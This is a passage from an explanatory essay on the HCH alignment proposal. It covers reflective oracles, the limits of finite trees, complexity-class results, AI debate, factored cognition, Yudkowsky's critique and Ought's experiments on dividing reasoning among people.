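Even when J is unique, the tree may not determine Hugh's answer. If Hugh always answers the opposite of his copy, *p* = 1/2 is the only solution, but nothing in the chain determines whether he says "yes" or "no". Now suppose he tosses a coin, and either says "yes" on heads or uses the toss to decide whether to repeat or reverse his copy's answer. Under both rules his chance of "yes" is 1/2 whatever J is, so J is unique. Under the first rule, his own toss determines his answer. Under the second, even a complete list of every copy's tosses would not determine it. Aldous and Bandyopadhyay point out that the equation alone cannot show whether the tree determines the answer at the root.

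### Reflective oracles

Christiano's use of Brouwer's theorem depends on the one-gigabyte limit. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) treats this kind of self-reference without such a limit, for programs that need to predict one another. Its example is Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. If each player is a program that simulates its opponent, the simulations never end. And if neither program randomizes its move, they can't both predict correctly, because the one about to lose would switch.

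Their solution is an oracle, an imaginary device that programs can query but that no ordinary program could replace. The oracle takes a fraction *p* and a program M, which may itself query the same oracle. It must return 1 if M's probability of returning 1 is above *p*, and 0 if that probability is below *p*. If the two are equal, it may return either at random. An oracle is *reflective* if it meets these requirements for every program that is certain to finish with a 0 or a 1.

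The Hugh who contradicts his copy corresponds to a program that asks the oracle whether the program will return 1 with probability above 1/2, then returns the opposite of the oracle's reply. If the oracle replied 1 more than half the time, the program would return 1 less than half the time, so the oracle should always have replied 0. Replying 0 more than half the time fails for the same reason. Replying 1 with probability exactly 1/2 is consistent, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that every valid reflective oracle must answer such a program this way.

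Fallenstein and colleagues prove that reflective oracles exist using an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Brouwer's theorem is not enough because it requires a continuous rule in finitely many dimensions, whereas an oracle must answer questions about infinitely many programs, and the correct reply jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold. Kakutani's theorem allows each point a range of permitted successors, so the proof can permit every mixture of 0 and 1 at the threshold, which fills the gap left by the jump. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) restates the proof more simply.

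This applies to HCH if each program is a simulation of Hugh that queries the oracle about other simulations of Hugh. The theorem then shows that at least one consistent set of answers exists, however long the questions are. A reflective oracle can answer questions about computations of any length, which makes it much more powerful than Hugh's copies. A version with limits on time and on the number of calls is closer to HCH with a budget.

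More than one set of answers can be consistent. If the program above returned the oracle's reply instead of the opposite, the oracle could consistently reply 1 always, never or half the time. Games can also have more than one solution. For example, two friends who each choose between two cafés and care only about meeting may both go to the first, both go to the second, or each toss a coin. All three are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither friend could do better by changing plans alone. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game there is a reflective oracle that leads the players to it. Whether the friends always meet or miss each other half the time can therefore depend on the oracle.

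The answer is even less determined for programs that may never finish. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) defines the oracle to act as if a program returned 1 with some probability between the chance that it finishes with 1 and the chance that it does not finish with 0. A program that ran through the whole 0.6 tree would have a 2/3 chance of finishing with "yes" and no chance of finishing with "no", so a reflective oracle may use any value from 2/3 to 1.

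Kusum deals with this by fixing one reflective oracle at the start and proving everything relative to it. This is enough for a theory of prediction, because the theorems hold whichever oracle one fixes, but it is not enough for Hugh if the recommendation is surgery under one oracle and glasses under another. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) describes a procedure that builds up partial oracles step by step, backtracks when one cannot be extended, and in the limit settles on a particular reflective oracle. Hugh could make such a procedure part of the definition and would then have exactly one answer. But where several oracles are consistent, the one he gets may depend on the order in which the search tries the candidates, which has nothing to do with what Hugh would think on reflection.

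## What limits on depth and budget change

Nobody can run an endless tree, so getting an answer requires stopping it somewhere. A stopping point also removes the choice between consistent oracles, which had made Hugh's recommendation depend on the order of a search, because the copies at the bottom answer without help and every other answer follows from theirs. But someone has to decide where the bottom is and what the copies there do, and those decisions can determine whether Hugh has the operation.

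### Four ways to stop the tree

The simplest limit is a fixed number of levels. In a tree of depth ten, the copies on the tenth level have no machine to consult and must answer by themselves. In a comment on Christiano's post, Rafael Harth similarly builds predictor-based HCH from the bottom up. The prediction algorithm first learns to predict Hugh alone, and each further level requires another round of training that builds on the last.

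The depth limit can also be included in each question as a countdown. If the root receives the number 9, he marks his own questions with an 8, and so on down to the copies who receive a 0 and answer alone. The tree has the same ten levels, but each copy now knows how many remain below him. A copy who receives a 7 can pass on a hard problem whole, but one who receives a 1 should ask only for something a person can look up, because the copies he consults can't ask anyone else.

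The countdown also breaks the circle in which "Would I regret the operation?" leads to "Is it a good idea?" and back. When the question comes up again, it has a lower number, so it counts as a different question and the two answers need not agree. This works only if the number goes down. Suppose Hugh has to lower it himself, and a copy who receives a question marked 7 absent-mindedly passes it on still marked 7. The next copy is the same man with the same message, so he makes the same mistake, and the chain never ends. It is safer to have the machine do the subtraction.

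A budget limits the total number of copies in the tree. Suppose the root, Hugh, has a budget of 1,000. He counts as one copy and divides the other 999 among his questions, and each copy who receives a share does the same. The tree could be one root with 999 leaves or a chain of 1,000 copies. Hugh can concentrate the work where the problem is hard, but he has to guess where that is before anyone has worked on it. If he gives 900 copies to a question about prices that one leaf answers in five minutes, most of the budget is wasted unless the unused part is returned with the answer.

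Richard Kennaway's rule, that Hugh may only ask about something "smaller", needs a measure of size. The number of moves left works for chess, and the length of the list works for sorting. Word count is a poor measure for questions, because "Is surgery a good idea?" is shorter than most of the easy factual questions that would help answer it. The rule also guarantees less than a depth limit does, because it could allow the root to choose any whole number and count down from there. Every chain would end, but the rule alone would not set a maximum number of levels.

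### Why a finite tree has one answer

Whichever limit applies, some copies will have no one to consult, and the *leaf rule* fixes what they do. They might give their best unaided guess, toss a coin, or reply "I don't know". Write D₁ for the leaf rule, meaning the probability of every possible answer to every question when a leaf receives it. Then let

D₂ = R^D₁, D₃ = R^D₂, and so on

where R^D is, as before, the way Hugh answers when he has access to D. A root with ten levels answers according to D₁₀. Each line follows from the one before it, so if two people agree about Hugh, his room and the leaf rule, they must also agree about D₁₀. The same argument works for a budget, starting with trees of one copy and moving up to larger ones.

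If neither Hugh nor the leaves ever act at random, the root gives one definite answer. Otherwise the tree defines a single probability for each possible answer. This doesn't require Brouwer's theorem, because the equation D = R^D no longer has to hold, so D₁₀ and D₁₁ may be completely different.

### One more level can reverse the answer

For the Hugh who always contradicts his copy, the answer depends on whether the tree has an odd or even number of levels. If the leaf says "yes" to surgery, a two-level tree gives "no" and a three-level tree gives "yes". With ten levels he keeps his glasses, and with eleven he has the operation. The endless version had a single solution, a probability of 1/2, but adding levels to a finite tree never brings its answer closer to that.

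If Hugh only repeats what the copy he consults tells him, the root returns the leaf's answer at any depth. If the leaf has to guess, a thousand levels of copies pass up that guess without improving it. If the leaf may say "I don't know", the root returns that, which is at least accurate.

In the vote among three copies, the leaves' probability of saying "yes" determines which of the equation's solutions the root approaches as the tree gets deeper. If the leaves say "yes" 60 per cent of the time, the root approaches certainty of "yes". With ten levels, the chance that the root says "no" is about two in a billion billion. If the leaves say "yes" 40 per cent of the time, the root becomes just as certain of "no". Anyone who saw only the root's near-certainty would think the copies had found overwhelming evidence. The root stays at 1/2 only if the leaves are exactly balanced.

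In a ten-level tree, even the Hugh who thinks for himself one time in ten gets his answer straight from the leaf rule 39 per cent of the time.

A finite limit therefore picks an answer without giving a reason to believe it. Whoever chose ten levels over eleven presumably did so to limit computation, not because of anything about Hugh's eyes. One precaution is to run the tree at several depths and with several leaf rules, and check whether the root's answer changes. Changing the depth exposes the Hugh who contradicts his copy, and changing the leaf rule exposes the repeater and the voters. But if the answer stays the same, that shows only that the limit did not matter, since a copy who ignores all his replies would also give the same answer every time.

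Including the limit in the question often helps, as in the chess questions that counted down from 50 moves. A leaf with no levels left can only guess whether White can win at all, but he can tell from the board whether White can force checkmate in zero more moves. With questions limited this way, the root can correctly learn that White has no forced win within 50 moves. He then has to remember that his question had this limit and that White may still win in 51.

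### A billion days of work and ten days of thought

Vladimir Slepnev proposed his tree of ten levels, with one day and ten questions for each copy, because without limits on resources he felt his intuition "slides off the model". Adding up the levels gives

1 + 10 + 100 + … + 1,000,000,000 = 1,111,111,111

person-days, or just over three million years of labour. Nine-tenths of it is the work of the leaves, who have no help and see only the smallest pieces of the problem. An eleventh level would multiply the total by ten.

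Yet the path from the root to any leaf passes through ten people, who have one day each. The tree does more labour than any university, but a line of thought can run for only a day before somebody has to write it down and hand it to a person who knows nothing about it.

For a given budget, paths are longer when each copy asks fewer questions. If each copy asks two, a tree with ten levels takes only 1,023 person-days, or less than three years of one person's time. A budget of about 1.1 billion person-days would allow thirty levels, with thirty days of work along each path. If each copy asks only one question, the tree becomes a relay again, with the whole budget on one path.

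Ideas can build on one another for far longer than ten days if each copy waits for a reply before writing the next question. What a hundred million copies found out in answering the root's first question can then influence the hundred million who work on the second, though only through short messages passed on by the root or some other copy. The tree can finish in about ten days if every copy sends all ten questions at once, but it takes the full three million years if each copy asks one at a time and only one person is ever at work. Hugh would notice neither delay, since the definition has him frozen until the reply arrives.

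Christiano guessed that this tree could start without calculus and reach general relativity, but he added that it "depends on the human". Slepnev asked him to describe a copy's typical day at each level. An answer would have been a good test of the guess, but the thread ends without one.

### Replacing Hugh with an algorithm

Theorists who study HCH as a model of computation replace Hugh with a *polynomial-time* algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, the length of the question. Without copies to consult, such algorithms can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which includes sorting a list and multiplying numbers.

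Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, collected results of this kind in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). He says a proposal "accesses" a class of problems if, for each problem in the class, the worker has some strategy that makes every perfectly trained model answer correctly. For HCH, perfect training means the model gives exactly the answers the worker would give with access to the model. The worker need not be able to check these answers, but has reason to trust them if he knows the training was perfect.

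If the total number of copies is polynomial in the size of the question, *n*, the tree solves nothing outside P, because a single polynomial-time worker could do all the copies' work, only more slowly. The tree can solve problems outside P only when the number of copies can grow exponentially.

**Polynomial depth and short messages.** A tree of copies can work out whether the first player can force a win in a game that lasts *n* moves, with two choices at each move. At each move, a copy asks two questions, one for each choice. If it is the first player's turn, the copy reports a win for that player if either reply is a win. If it is the opponent's turn, both replies must be wins. The tree has *n* + 1 levels and up to 2ⁿ leaves, but each copy does little work. Games of this kind are as hard as anything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory,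 however long it takes. The tree can therefore solve every problem in PSPACE.

It also can't do more than that, because a single computer can go through the tree one branch at a time, keeping in memory only the copies on the path to the one currently working. When it finishes a branch, it keeps the reply and erases the rest. A polynomial number of levels, each with a polynomial amount of notes, fits into polynomial memory.

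Hubinger's original proof for PSPACE instead uses a Turing machine, an idealized computer with a long tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a short list of internal states. The first copy receives the whole tape, carries out one step, and sends the altered tape to the next copy. When the machine stops, the copies pass the answer back up to the first one. The tree of copies never branches, but it may need exponentially many levels, because a machine with little memory can still run for a very long time.

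When depth is unlimited but messages must be short, copies can't pass along the whole tape of a machine that runs for an exponential number of steps, because the tape can be exponentially long. A comment under Hubinger's post showed that a copy can instead ask what one cell contains at one moment. Hubinger, who had been working on a similar proof, agreed that the comment was right.

Suppose a copy has to say what is in cell *x* at time *t*. The head can move only one cell per step, so the answer depends on cells *x* − 1, *x* and *x* + 1 at time *t* − 1. He asks other copies what was in each of those cells, whether the head was there and what state the machine was in, then applies the machine's rules. The copies he asks do the same for time *t* − 2. At time 0 no copy needs to ask, because the tape contains only the original problem. The root gets the verdict by asking about the cell where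 the machine leaves its result, at a time by which the machine must have finished.

The questions stay short because an exponentially large time or position can be written with only polynomially many digits. If the machine runs for a trillion steps, for example, *t* has at most thirteen digits. The tree can therefore solve every problem in EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time.

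Going back ten steps takes 88,573 copies. But the three questions about one cell overlap heavily with those about its neighbours, so the copies face at most 121 different questions. If the answers were stored, each of these questions would need to be worked out only once.

That overlap also gives the upper bound. If messages have polynomial length, there are only exponentially many possible questions. A computer can make a table with a row for each question and fill in the rows that a worker answers without help. It then goes through the table repeatedly, filling in each row that depends only on replies already in the table. This takes at most exponential time, so a tree in which every chain of questions ends cannot solve anything outside EXP. The argument does not apply to questions that run in a circle, because their rows stay empty.

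**Unlimited depth and pointers.** With pointers, Hubinger again has each copy pass on the whole tape. The next copy receives the cell under the head and two pointers, one for the tape on each side. Each pointer works like a sealed envelope containing one symbol and another envelope, and so on to the end of the tape. To move the head, the copy opens one envelope and adds a symbol to the front of the other. This takes the same short time however long the tape is, so the copies can carry out any computation that eventually stops. The tree can therefore solve every *decidable* problem, meaning every yes/no problem that some program always answers correctly in a finite time. It cannot solve more, because an ordinary program could simulate any tree of such copies that finishes.

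Hubinger describes all the results on his list as lower bounds, so they leave open whether a proposal could do better. For HCH, an older theory supplies the matching upper bounds. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer studied *alternating* machines, which can branch at each step and accept either if one branch succeeds or if all of them do. Such a machine can simulate a copy by guessing the replies he will get and then checking every one. The depth of the tree corresponds to the machine's running time, and the length of the messages to its memory. They proved that alternating machines solve exactly the problems in PSPACE when limited to polynomial time, and exactly those in EXP when limited only to polynomial memory.

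| Limit on the tree | Messages | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial number of copies | Short | P |
| Polynomial depth | Short | PSPACE |
| No limit on depth, but every chain ends | Short | EXP |
| No limit on depth, but every chain ends | With pointers | All decidable problems |

Mathematicians have proved that EXP contains problems outside P. They believe that PSPACE does too but haven't proved it, so the first two rows could in principle cover the same problems.

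The last row somewhat overstates what pointers can do. In the relay, each copy carries out one step, so a computation of a trillion steps needs a trillion levels. A tape of unlimited length also needs an unlimited number of envelopes, each with its own label. There are only so many short labels, so some must be too long for a copy to read in full, and he has to pass them on anyway.

### Whether the proofs apply to anything people can build

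One of the first commenters under Hubinger's post used these results to object that the existing safety arguments for HCH and similar schemes do not establish that any real system would be safe. Those arguments are about a perfectly trained model of HCH, which would solve problems outside P. Nobody can build such a model, because no machine that can be built solves those problems, at least not as they get large.

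Hubinger largely accepted the reasoning. He agreed that a conclusion about the ideal model need not carry over to a real one, but did not think this was necessarily bad news. He thought it meant that people need to find guarantees that still hold when training falls short of the ideal.

Another commenter thought the objection took the proofs too literally. He can solve small instances of some problems that are probably outside P, but he can't multiply a trillion numbers, although multiplication is in P. He wrote, "Complexity classes impose scaling limits; humans have resource limits". He read the polynomial-time worker as a stand-in for a person, and the theorems as an illustration of how a weak ability might become a stronger one. He also saw some use in checking the ideal case, just as he would have more faith in a learning algorithm if someone had proved that it reaches the right answer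 with unlimited data and computing power.

This reply preserves the proofs by claiming less for them, and Slepnev's tree shows how much less. Ten levels of ten questions multiply the work by about 1.1 billion, however long the question is. Complexity theory ignores fixed multiples like this, so the tree is still in P, like Hugh on his own. If Christiano is right that the tree could get from no calculus to general relativity, the theory puts a man who can do that in the same class as one who can't.

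The commenter who defended the proofs still found those about Turing machines less convincing than the earlier one for *debate*, a proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge. Nobody expects Hugh's copies to think about eye surgery by simulating a Turing machine. In a debate, however, the two sides narrow down the point on which they disagree, and the debate proof, which concerns PSPACE, works the same way, by following one line of play through a game.

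Debate also shows how somebody might use a very large tree without running it. If two debaters disagree about what the copy at the root of Slepnev's tree would say, they must also disagree about at least one of the ten replies that copy would get, so they move to the copy that gave that reply and repeat the process. After nine such moves they reach a leaf, and the judge has looked at the work of ten copies out of more than a billion. But the honest debater has to know which replies are right, and he may need the whole tree to find out.

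*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) identifies a weakness in the original debate proposal, which is that the honest side may have to simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the newer model instead requires an honest strategy that a debater can carry out efficiently. The newer model also treats human judgment as an oracle that either side can consult in one step, so the number of questions put to the human can be counted. Under suitable assumptions, the judge can then check any polynomial-time computation, including one that depends on human judgments, with a constant number of questions to the human.

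More recent work continues in this direction. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures how much of the transcript the judge must look at, on the grounds that human time is one of the most expensive resources. *How to Avoid Debate* drops the second debater, because it may be unrealistic to assume two equally able systems, one of them truthful. Such results provide the kind of guarantees Hubinger asked for, but only for checking a computation that somebody has already specified. HCH is not such a computation, since nobody has written down what Hugh would do.

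The objection matters less when HCH serves as a definition, because a definition of enlightened judgment can refer to a tree that nobody can run, just as a definition of a circle refers to a line without thickness. The objection matters again if someone offers the theorems as evidence that the tree would be wise. The theorems assume workers who follow their instructions perfectly through an exponential number of levels and never need to understand what the machine is computing.

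### Oracles that respect a time limit

The reflective oracles of Fallenstein and colleagues have no time limits, which makes them a poor model of people who get a day each. A *bounded reflective oracle*, defined in *Bounded Oracle Induction*, is a closer model. It takes the same queries, about whether a program A returns 1 with probability above *p*, but it has to be right only if A stays within a time limit and consults the oracle only about programs that also stay within it. If A exceeds the limit, the oracle may answer at random, as it may when the probability is exactly *p*.

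HCH is the special case in which the program is a simulation of Hugh, who may ask only about further simulations of Hugh with access to the same oracle. Conversely, Hugh can imitate any other program of this kind by working through its steps on paper and having a copy run each program that the program asks about.

It is less obvious how to set the time limit. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* shows that limiting each call is not enough if the limit depends on the call's contents. For example, if a copy may work for as many minutes as the number on his question, a copy who receives a 10 and makes no progress can spend his last minute passing on the problem with the number 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The next copy can pass it on with 2¹⁰²⁴, a 309-digit number that takes him a few minutes to write down. Nobody has broken the rule, but within a few levels somebody has enough time to finish any computation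 that ever finishes. The remedy is to work out one limit from the original question and apply it to every later call.

This remedy limits how long each copy works and how much he can write, but the copies can still consult one another in a circle. With a time limit alone, the Hugh who contradicts his copy can still ask the same question forever, and the consistent probability is still 1/2. To prevent this, the oracle also needs a budget for the total size of the tree of calls, which Hugh divides among his questions. A copy can then consult only copies with smaller budgets than his own. He can no longer ask what he would say with his full budget, the question that originally made the definition recursive.

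Even with both limits, the answer may not be unique. A simulation of Hugh might ask whether a fair coin lands heads with probability above 1/2, and choose between surgery and glasses based on the reply. Because the probability is exactly 1/2, the oracle may give either answer, so the problem arises even in a tree with only two levels. HCH avoids it because Hugh's copies give him an answer rather than a comparison between probabilities. Programs that exceed the time limit also leave the oracle's answer undetermined, which a leaf rule would fix.

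The oracle is also stronger than a copy because it can compare a probability with a threshold. Suppose a program picks a random 20-digit password and returns 1 if it opens a certain file. Hugh could ask whether the program returns 1 with probability above one in two hundred billion billion. If any password works, the probability is at least twice that, and if none does, it is zero, so he learns from one reply whether a working password exists. If he could only ask copies to try passwords at random, he would need around a hundred billion billion of them. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* uses this trick to show that the limited oracle helps with problems that are easy for anyone who guesses the right string. For problems that need a lot of time but little memory, it uses a relay in which each program does a little work and passes the page to the next. Its author described these results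 as the product of about two hours' work, and a commenter pointed out that the proof that such oracles exist was not yet rigorous. The post gives no upper bound on what these oracles can do.

A larger budget allows more copies of Hugh, but each copy approaches its question as Hugh would have on the day he was copied. *Bounded Oracle Induction* describes a system that can change its approach by running many strategies for using the oracle in parallel and giving more weight to those whose predictions turn out well. HCH receives no such feedback. If Hugh habitually divides problems badly, his copies will do the same at every level added to the tree.

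## Whether hard thinking can be divided among short-lived copies

Even if Hugh divides problems as well as anyone could, some may be impossible to divide into pieces that a person can finish in a day. *Factored cognition* is the hypothesis that people can divide hard thinking into small tasks for workers who each see only their own part. HCH relies on it because each copy does only a small task. If the hypothesis is false, a finite tree still gives a definite answer, but the answer may be little better than what Hugh would say after working alone for a day.

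A LessWrong user asked where people got the idea that HCH would bring the same benefits as one human thinking for a long time. One reply was that this need not be literally true, because a large team of non-experts that is as capable as one expert may be enough to make AI systems safe. A definition of enlightened judgment needs more, because Hugh wants to know what he would conclude after long reflection, and an expert's skill is only part of that.

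### Problems that come apart easily

An example in the same discussion suits the hypothesis well. Hugh wants to buy a house and would consider 300 cities, each with 30 neighbourhoods. He cares about 30 features of a neighbourhood, such as safety, price and walkability. Given a very long time, he would visit every neighbourhood. Instead, he can assign one copy to each feature of each neighbourhood, which takes 270,000 copies. Other copies combine the 30 reports on each neighbourhood into one verdict, and a 14-round knockout tournament picks the best of the 9,000 neighbourhoods.

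The sceptic replied that dividing hard thinking among copies assumes that problems can be split into parts that can be solved separately. House-hunting mostly can, since the crime rate in one town does not depend on the price of a flat in another.

In his Arbital essay, Christiano starts from chess, where Hugh can judge a position perfectly by asking about the positions one move later, but concedes that most questions do not break down so neatly. For a question like how best to get to the moon, he relies on search. Hugh splits the possible proposals into two groups, asks a copy for the best proposal in each group, and compares the two winners. The split can be mindless, such as by first letter, or it can follow the subject, such as by where the rocket gets its energy. Each copy splits his own group in the same way until only one proposal is left. Because a good proposal is already somewhere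 in the list, nobody has to think of one, and Hugh only has to tell which of two proposals is better.

A mindless search needs an enormous number of copies. Vladimir Slepnev's ten-level tree has a billion copies at the bottom. If each considers one proposal, the tree can check every string of six letters but not every string of seven, and even seven letters are too few to describe a moon rocket. A limited tree therefore has to split proposals by subject, which takes some knowledge of the subject. Comparing two rocket designs is also an engineering problem, so the copy who compares them has to divide that problem too.

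Christiano answers that, before starting on a problem, a copy can ask how to approach it, which lines of reasoning and experiments look most relevant, what he may have overlooked, and what could go wrong with his plan. He can also search for better ways of searching. Christiano expects that, with these techniques, his considered judgment about which physical theory best explains our observations would be as good as contemporary physics and would include many discoveries still to come. Christiano does not work through an example on that scale. His argument depends on the copies' advice about method making up for what none of them knows about the subject.

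### The four-year-old and universality

That advice would not help the four-year-old who consulted the oracle about political economy. Even if somebody told the child to ask for it, the copy who received the question and the copy who had to act on the reply would both be four. Adults with too little time have a similar problem. Christiano says that if he had only a few seconds, his own judgment would not be reasonable either, because he could not process the replies.

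Christiano hopes that an adult with a few days is past a threshold, and he calls this *universality*. Enough copies of someone past the threshold can work out what no single copy could, while adding copies of someone below it achieves almost nothing. Computers have a similar threshold. A pocket calculator cannot run a chess program however much time it has, but a very simple computer can run any program with enough time and memory. Christiano sees the same contrast in playing chess with the oracle's help. The child would still play terribly, while an adult would probably play perfectly.

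The chess example supports only a narrow kind of universality. The adult's advantage over the child is that he can reliably follow a rule: list the legal moves, ask about each one, and report the result. The proofs about trees of polynomial-time workers require only this ability. Anyone who can follow rules can carry out any program one step at a time, including a program that reasons better than he does. Political economy has no such rule, so the copies have to recognize good questions and good answers, and Christiano offers no proof that adults do this well enough for the tree to keep improving. He grants that a smarter version of himself might look back and say that the process was fine but the people in it were not smart enough to carry it out.

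### Learning calculus in a day

Under Christiano's post, Slepnev objected to the guess about general relativity, arguing that one day is not enough to become fluent even in calculus. The problem is how long each copy can work, which a larger tree does not change. If a subject takes one person two months to learn, it is not obvious that a billion separate days can replace those two months.

Suppose Hugh knows algebra but no calculus. A copy can estimate the area under a curve by cutting it into a thousand thin strips and asking other copies to add them up. Another copy can estimate the slope of the curve from two points close together. Both jobs fit easily into a day. But calculus is powerful largely because finding areas and finding slopes are opposite operations. A copy has to notice this and explain it in a message to another copy who met both ideas for the first time that morning. General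 relativity requires a version of calculus for curved spaces, which a copy would have only one day to learn and use.

With pointers, a copy could pass on a whole theory of curvature without reading it. This helps with applying a known result, but much less with recognizing that the theory is the right one for gravity, because the same copy has to understand both.

One defence of the tree compares it with a single person who thinks about the problem for a hundred years. She also divides the problem into smaller questions and works on them one at a time, and each question can depend on what she has found out so far. On this view, understanding a subject is a long series of small steps, so division alone cannot make the tree worse than her.

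The defence overlooks the skill she gains through practice. After a hundred integrals, she can often see at a glance how to do the next one, but she has probably never written down what changed, so a copy who inherits her notes gets the hundred answers without the skill.

Under HCH, Hugh can avoid the problem for calculus by studying it before he is copied or by giving each copy a few months to work. But he can't study in advance a subject that the tree is supposed to discover. If the copies' working time keeps growing for harder subjects, each copy faces the long solitary deliberation that Christiano wanted to avoid. The copies need enough time for the longest piece of learning that can't be passed on in writing, and nobody knows how long that is for general relativity.

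### Yudkowsky's critique

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related objection to capability amplification in 2018. Capability amplification is Christiano's term for making a system more capable by combining many weaker agents, as HCH does with copies of Hugh. As Yudkowsky remembered their conversations, Christiano had described people who live for one day and pass around one another's phone numbers, while none of them has any idea of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions, without understanding the language.

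Christiano had challenged Yudkowsky to name something such a system could not do. Yudkowsky chose inventing Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives, which measure how fast a slope is changing. The workers in his example start out knowing only arithmetic and are bright enough to understand algebra by the end of their day. Some uses of second derivatives have a familiar metaphor, such as acceleration, but he picked this method because he thought no metaphor would explain it well enough for somebody to use it in an engineering design. Even if such a metaphor existed, he thought people who did not understand calculus would be very unlikely to invent it.

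He allowed that the workers could succeed by operating a Turing machine that runs an intelligent program. They would then be like "an immortal dog" trained to work the machine. The theorems about HCH permit this, but it would make HCH a bad definition of Hugh's judgment, because his copies would only be operating a machine while the program did the thinking.

Yudkowsky also questioned whether more thinking always leads to better thinking. He imagined a program for the board game Go whose moves get somewhat better if it runs for longer. Engineers could train a second network to jump straight to the state the program reaches after 100 steps and continue from there. If the program's moves eventually stop improving, the second network only reaches the same limit sooner. AlphaGo became very strong at Go by a comparable method, but it had the rules of the game to determine who had won. Hugh's copies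 have no such score to check their reasoning against, so they can only get as far as Hugh's own standards would take him if he could think indefinitely.

Christiano agreed that amplification cannot do better than letting the human think for arbitrarily long. He did not consider this a strong objection, because he expected even humans with only a short time to converge eventually on good enough answers. He thought the two of them disagreed about whether people can decompose cognitive work, and he hoped to test this experimentally on simple tasks where their intuitions differed. He would not test Hessian-free optimization itself, because inventing new algorithms was well beyond the machine learning of the time.

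Yudkowsky accepted that "a civilization of long-lived Paul Christianos" would partly remove the difficulty. He set a one-day limit because engineers could not collect enough training examples if a person needed a month to produce each one. The definition of HCH requires no training examples, so Hugh can have a month. The critique is therefore stronger against systems people might build than against the ideal.

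### Intuitions that nobody can write down

Sometimes a thinker cannot explain how he reaches his conclusions. Alex Zhu raises this problem in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, using the example of the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. Ramanujan recorded nearly 3,900 results, and mathematicians have since proved almost all of them.

A friend once read Ramanujan a puzzle about a street of between 50 and 500 houses, numbered in order from 1. The numbers to the left of one house add up to the same total as the numbers to its right, and the solver has to find that house's number and the number of houses on the street. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved every puzzle of this kind at once. He said he had known immediately that the answer was a continued fraction, had asked himself which one,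 and then "the answer came to my mind".

Hugh's tree can solve the puzzle as stated. He gives each of about 450 copies one possible length for the street, and the copy who tries 288 finds that the house numbers on each side of house 204 add up to 20,706. Anyone can check this with two sums. But none of these copies has any reason to suspect that a single formula covers every such street, and a list of their results would not contain the formula.

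Zhu accepts that step-by-step reasoning is enough to verify Ramanujan's results but doubts that it could reproduce the intuitions behind them. He is challenging a more demanding version of universality, in which HCH must "epistemically dominate" other reasoners, meaning roughly that it must know whatever they know. Christiano had assumed that a tree could dominate any computation that a somewhat smaller tree could simulate. If so, HCH should dominate a theorem-proving program that reasons as Ramanujan did.

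One commenter guessed that the tree would have to analyze the program, work out why it succeeds, and then reason in the same way. He found this plausible but saw no reason why it should take little work. Understanding an opaque program might require new theory, and the work involved could grow much faster than the size of the program.

Another commenter on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* argued that Ramanujan's thinking partly resembled that of other brilliant mathematicians, so anyone who could imitate today's best could imitate him too. This makes Ramanujan less exceptional, but it does not show that Hugh could imitate him, because Hugh is not one of today's best mathematicians.

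In a later discussion, a defender of universality replied that a reasoner may use an intuition "because it works". If Ramanujan's claims keep turning out to be true, Hugh can trust the next one without knowing where it came from. This trust becomes risky when the source might have some reason to be right only in the cases Hugh can check. The reply is a good answer to whether Hugh should believe a Ramanujan he already has, but it doesn't provide him with one. If the person in the tree is Ramanujan, every copy has his flashes of insight and nobody needs to write them down, but a tree of Hughs has only Hugh's.

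### People who saw only part of the problem

In a progress update, Ought (2018) described two web applications for testing factored cognition on people. Mosaic required participants to work through recursive questions and answers. Relay dropped this requirement so that Ought could see how people would divide a problem if nobody told them how.

Relay used maths problems that call for some programming. A typical problem for this sort of game starts from the fact that the digits of 41063625, which is 345 cubed, can be rearranged to form two other cubes. The task is to find the smallest cube whose digits can be arranged to form exactly five cubes. *Solving math problems by relay* includes a recollection of a problem about prime numbers. An obvious intermediate step was a fast test for whether a number is prime, which someone could program in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.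 This worked because programmers already know what such a test is for. A team that had never heard of prime numbers would have had to invent the idea before anyone could hand over the job.

The groups had difficulty with the problems. One of the experimenters could not tell whether this was due to the choice of problems, the make-up of the teams or the software, and thought little could be concluded from the experiment about factored cognition.

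Ought then moved from dividing tasks to dividing the evaluation of an expert's work. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) tested whether people could judge an argument when each of them saw only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they thought was at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The expert then built the best case for the claim from subclaims, each supported by a few short quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step. Judges who had not read the review each estimated how likely a single step was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed.

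Judges who saw only the bare claim and had to guess got 20 of 51 right, which is no better than chance. With the full argument, Ought accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, so it classified 69 per cent correctly. Under the same scoring, the figure was 65 per cent with a simpler argument, in which quotations supported the claim directly, and 55 per cent with the bare claim.

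These figures overstate how well the method worked, because Ought chose the pass marks after seeing the data, separately for each kind of argument. With two other settings, the full arguments scored 59 and 55 per cent. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. Ought's employees wrote the arguments and were told to choose claims that suited the longer kind. Some judges of the longer arguments also had more text to read. Ought concluded that judges can detect some bad arguments one step at a time, but did not conclude that the extra level helped.

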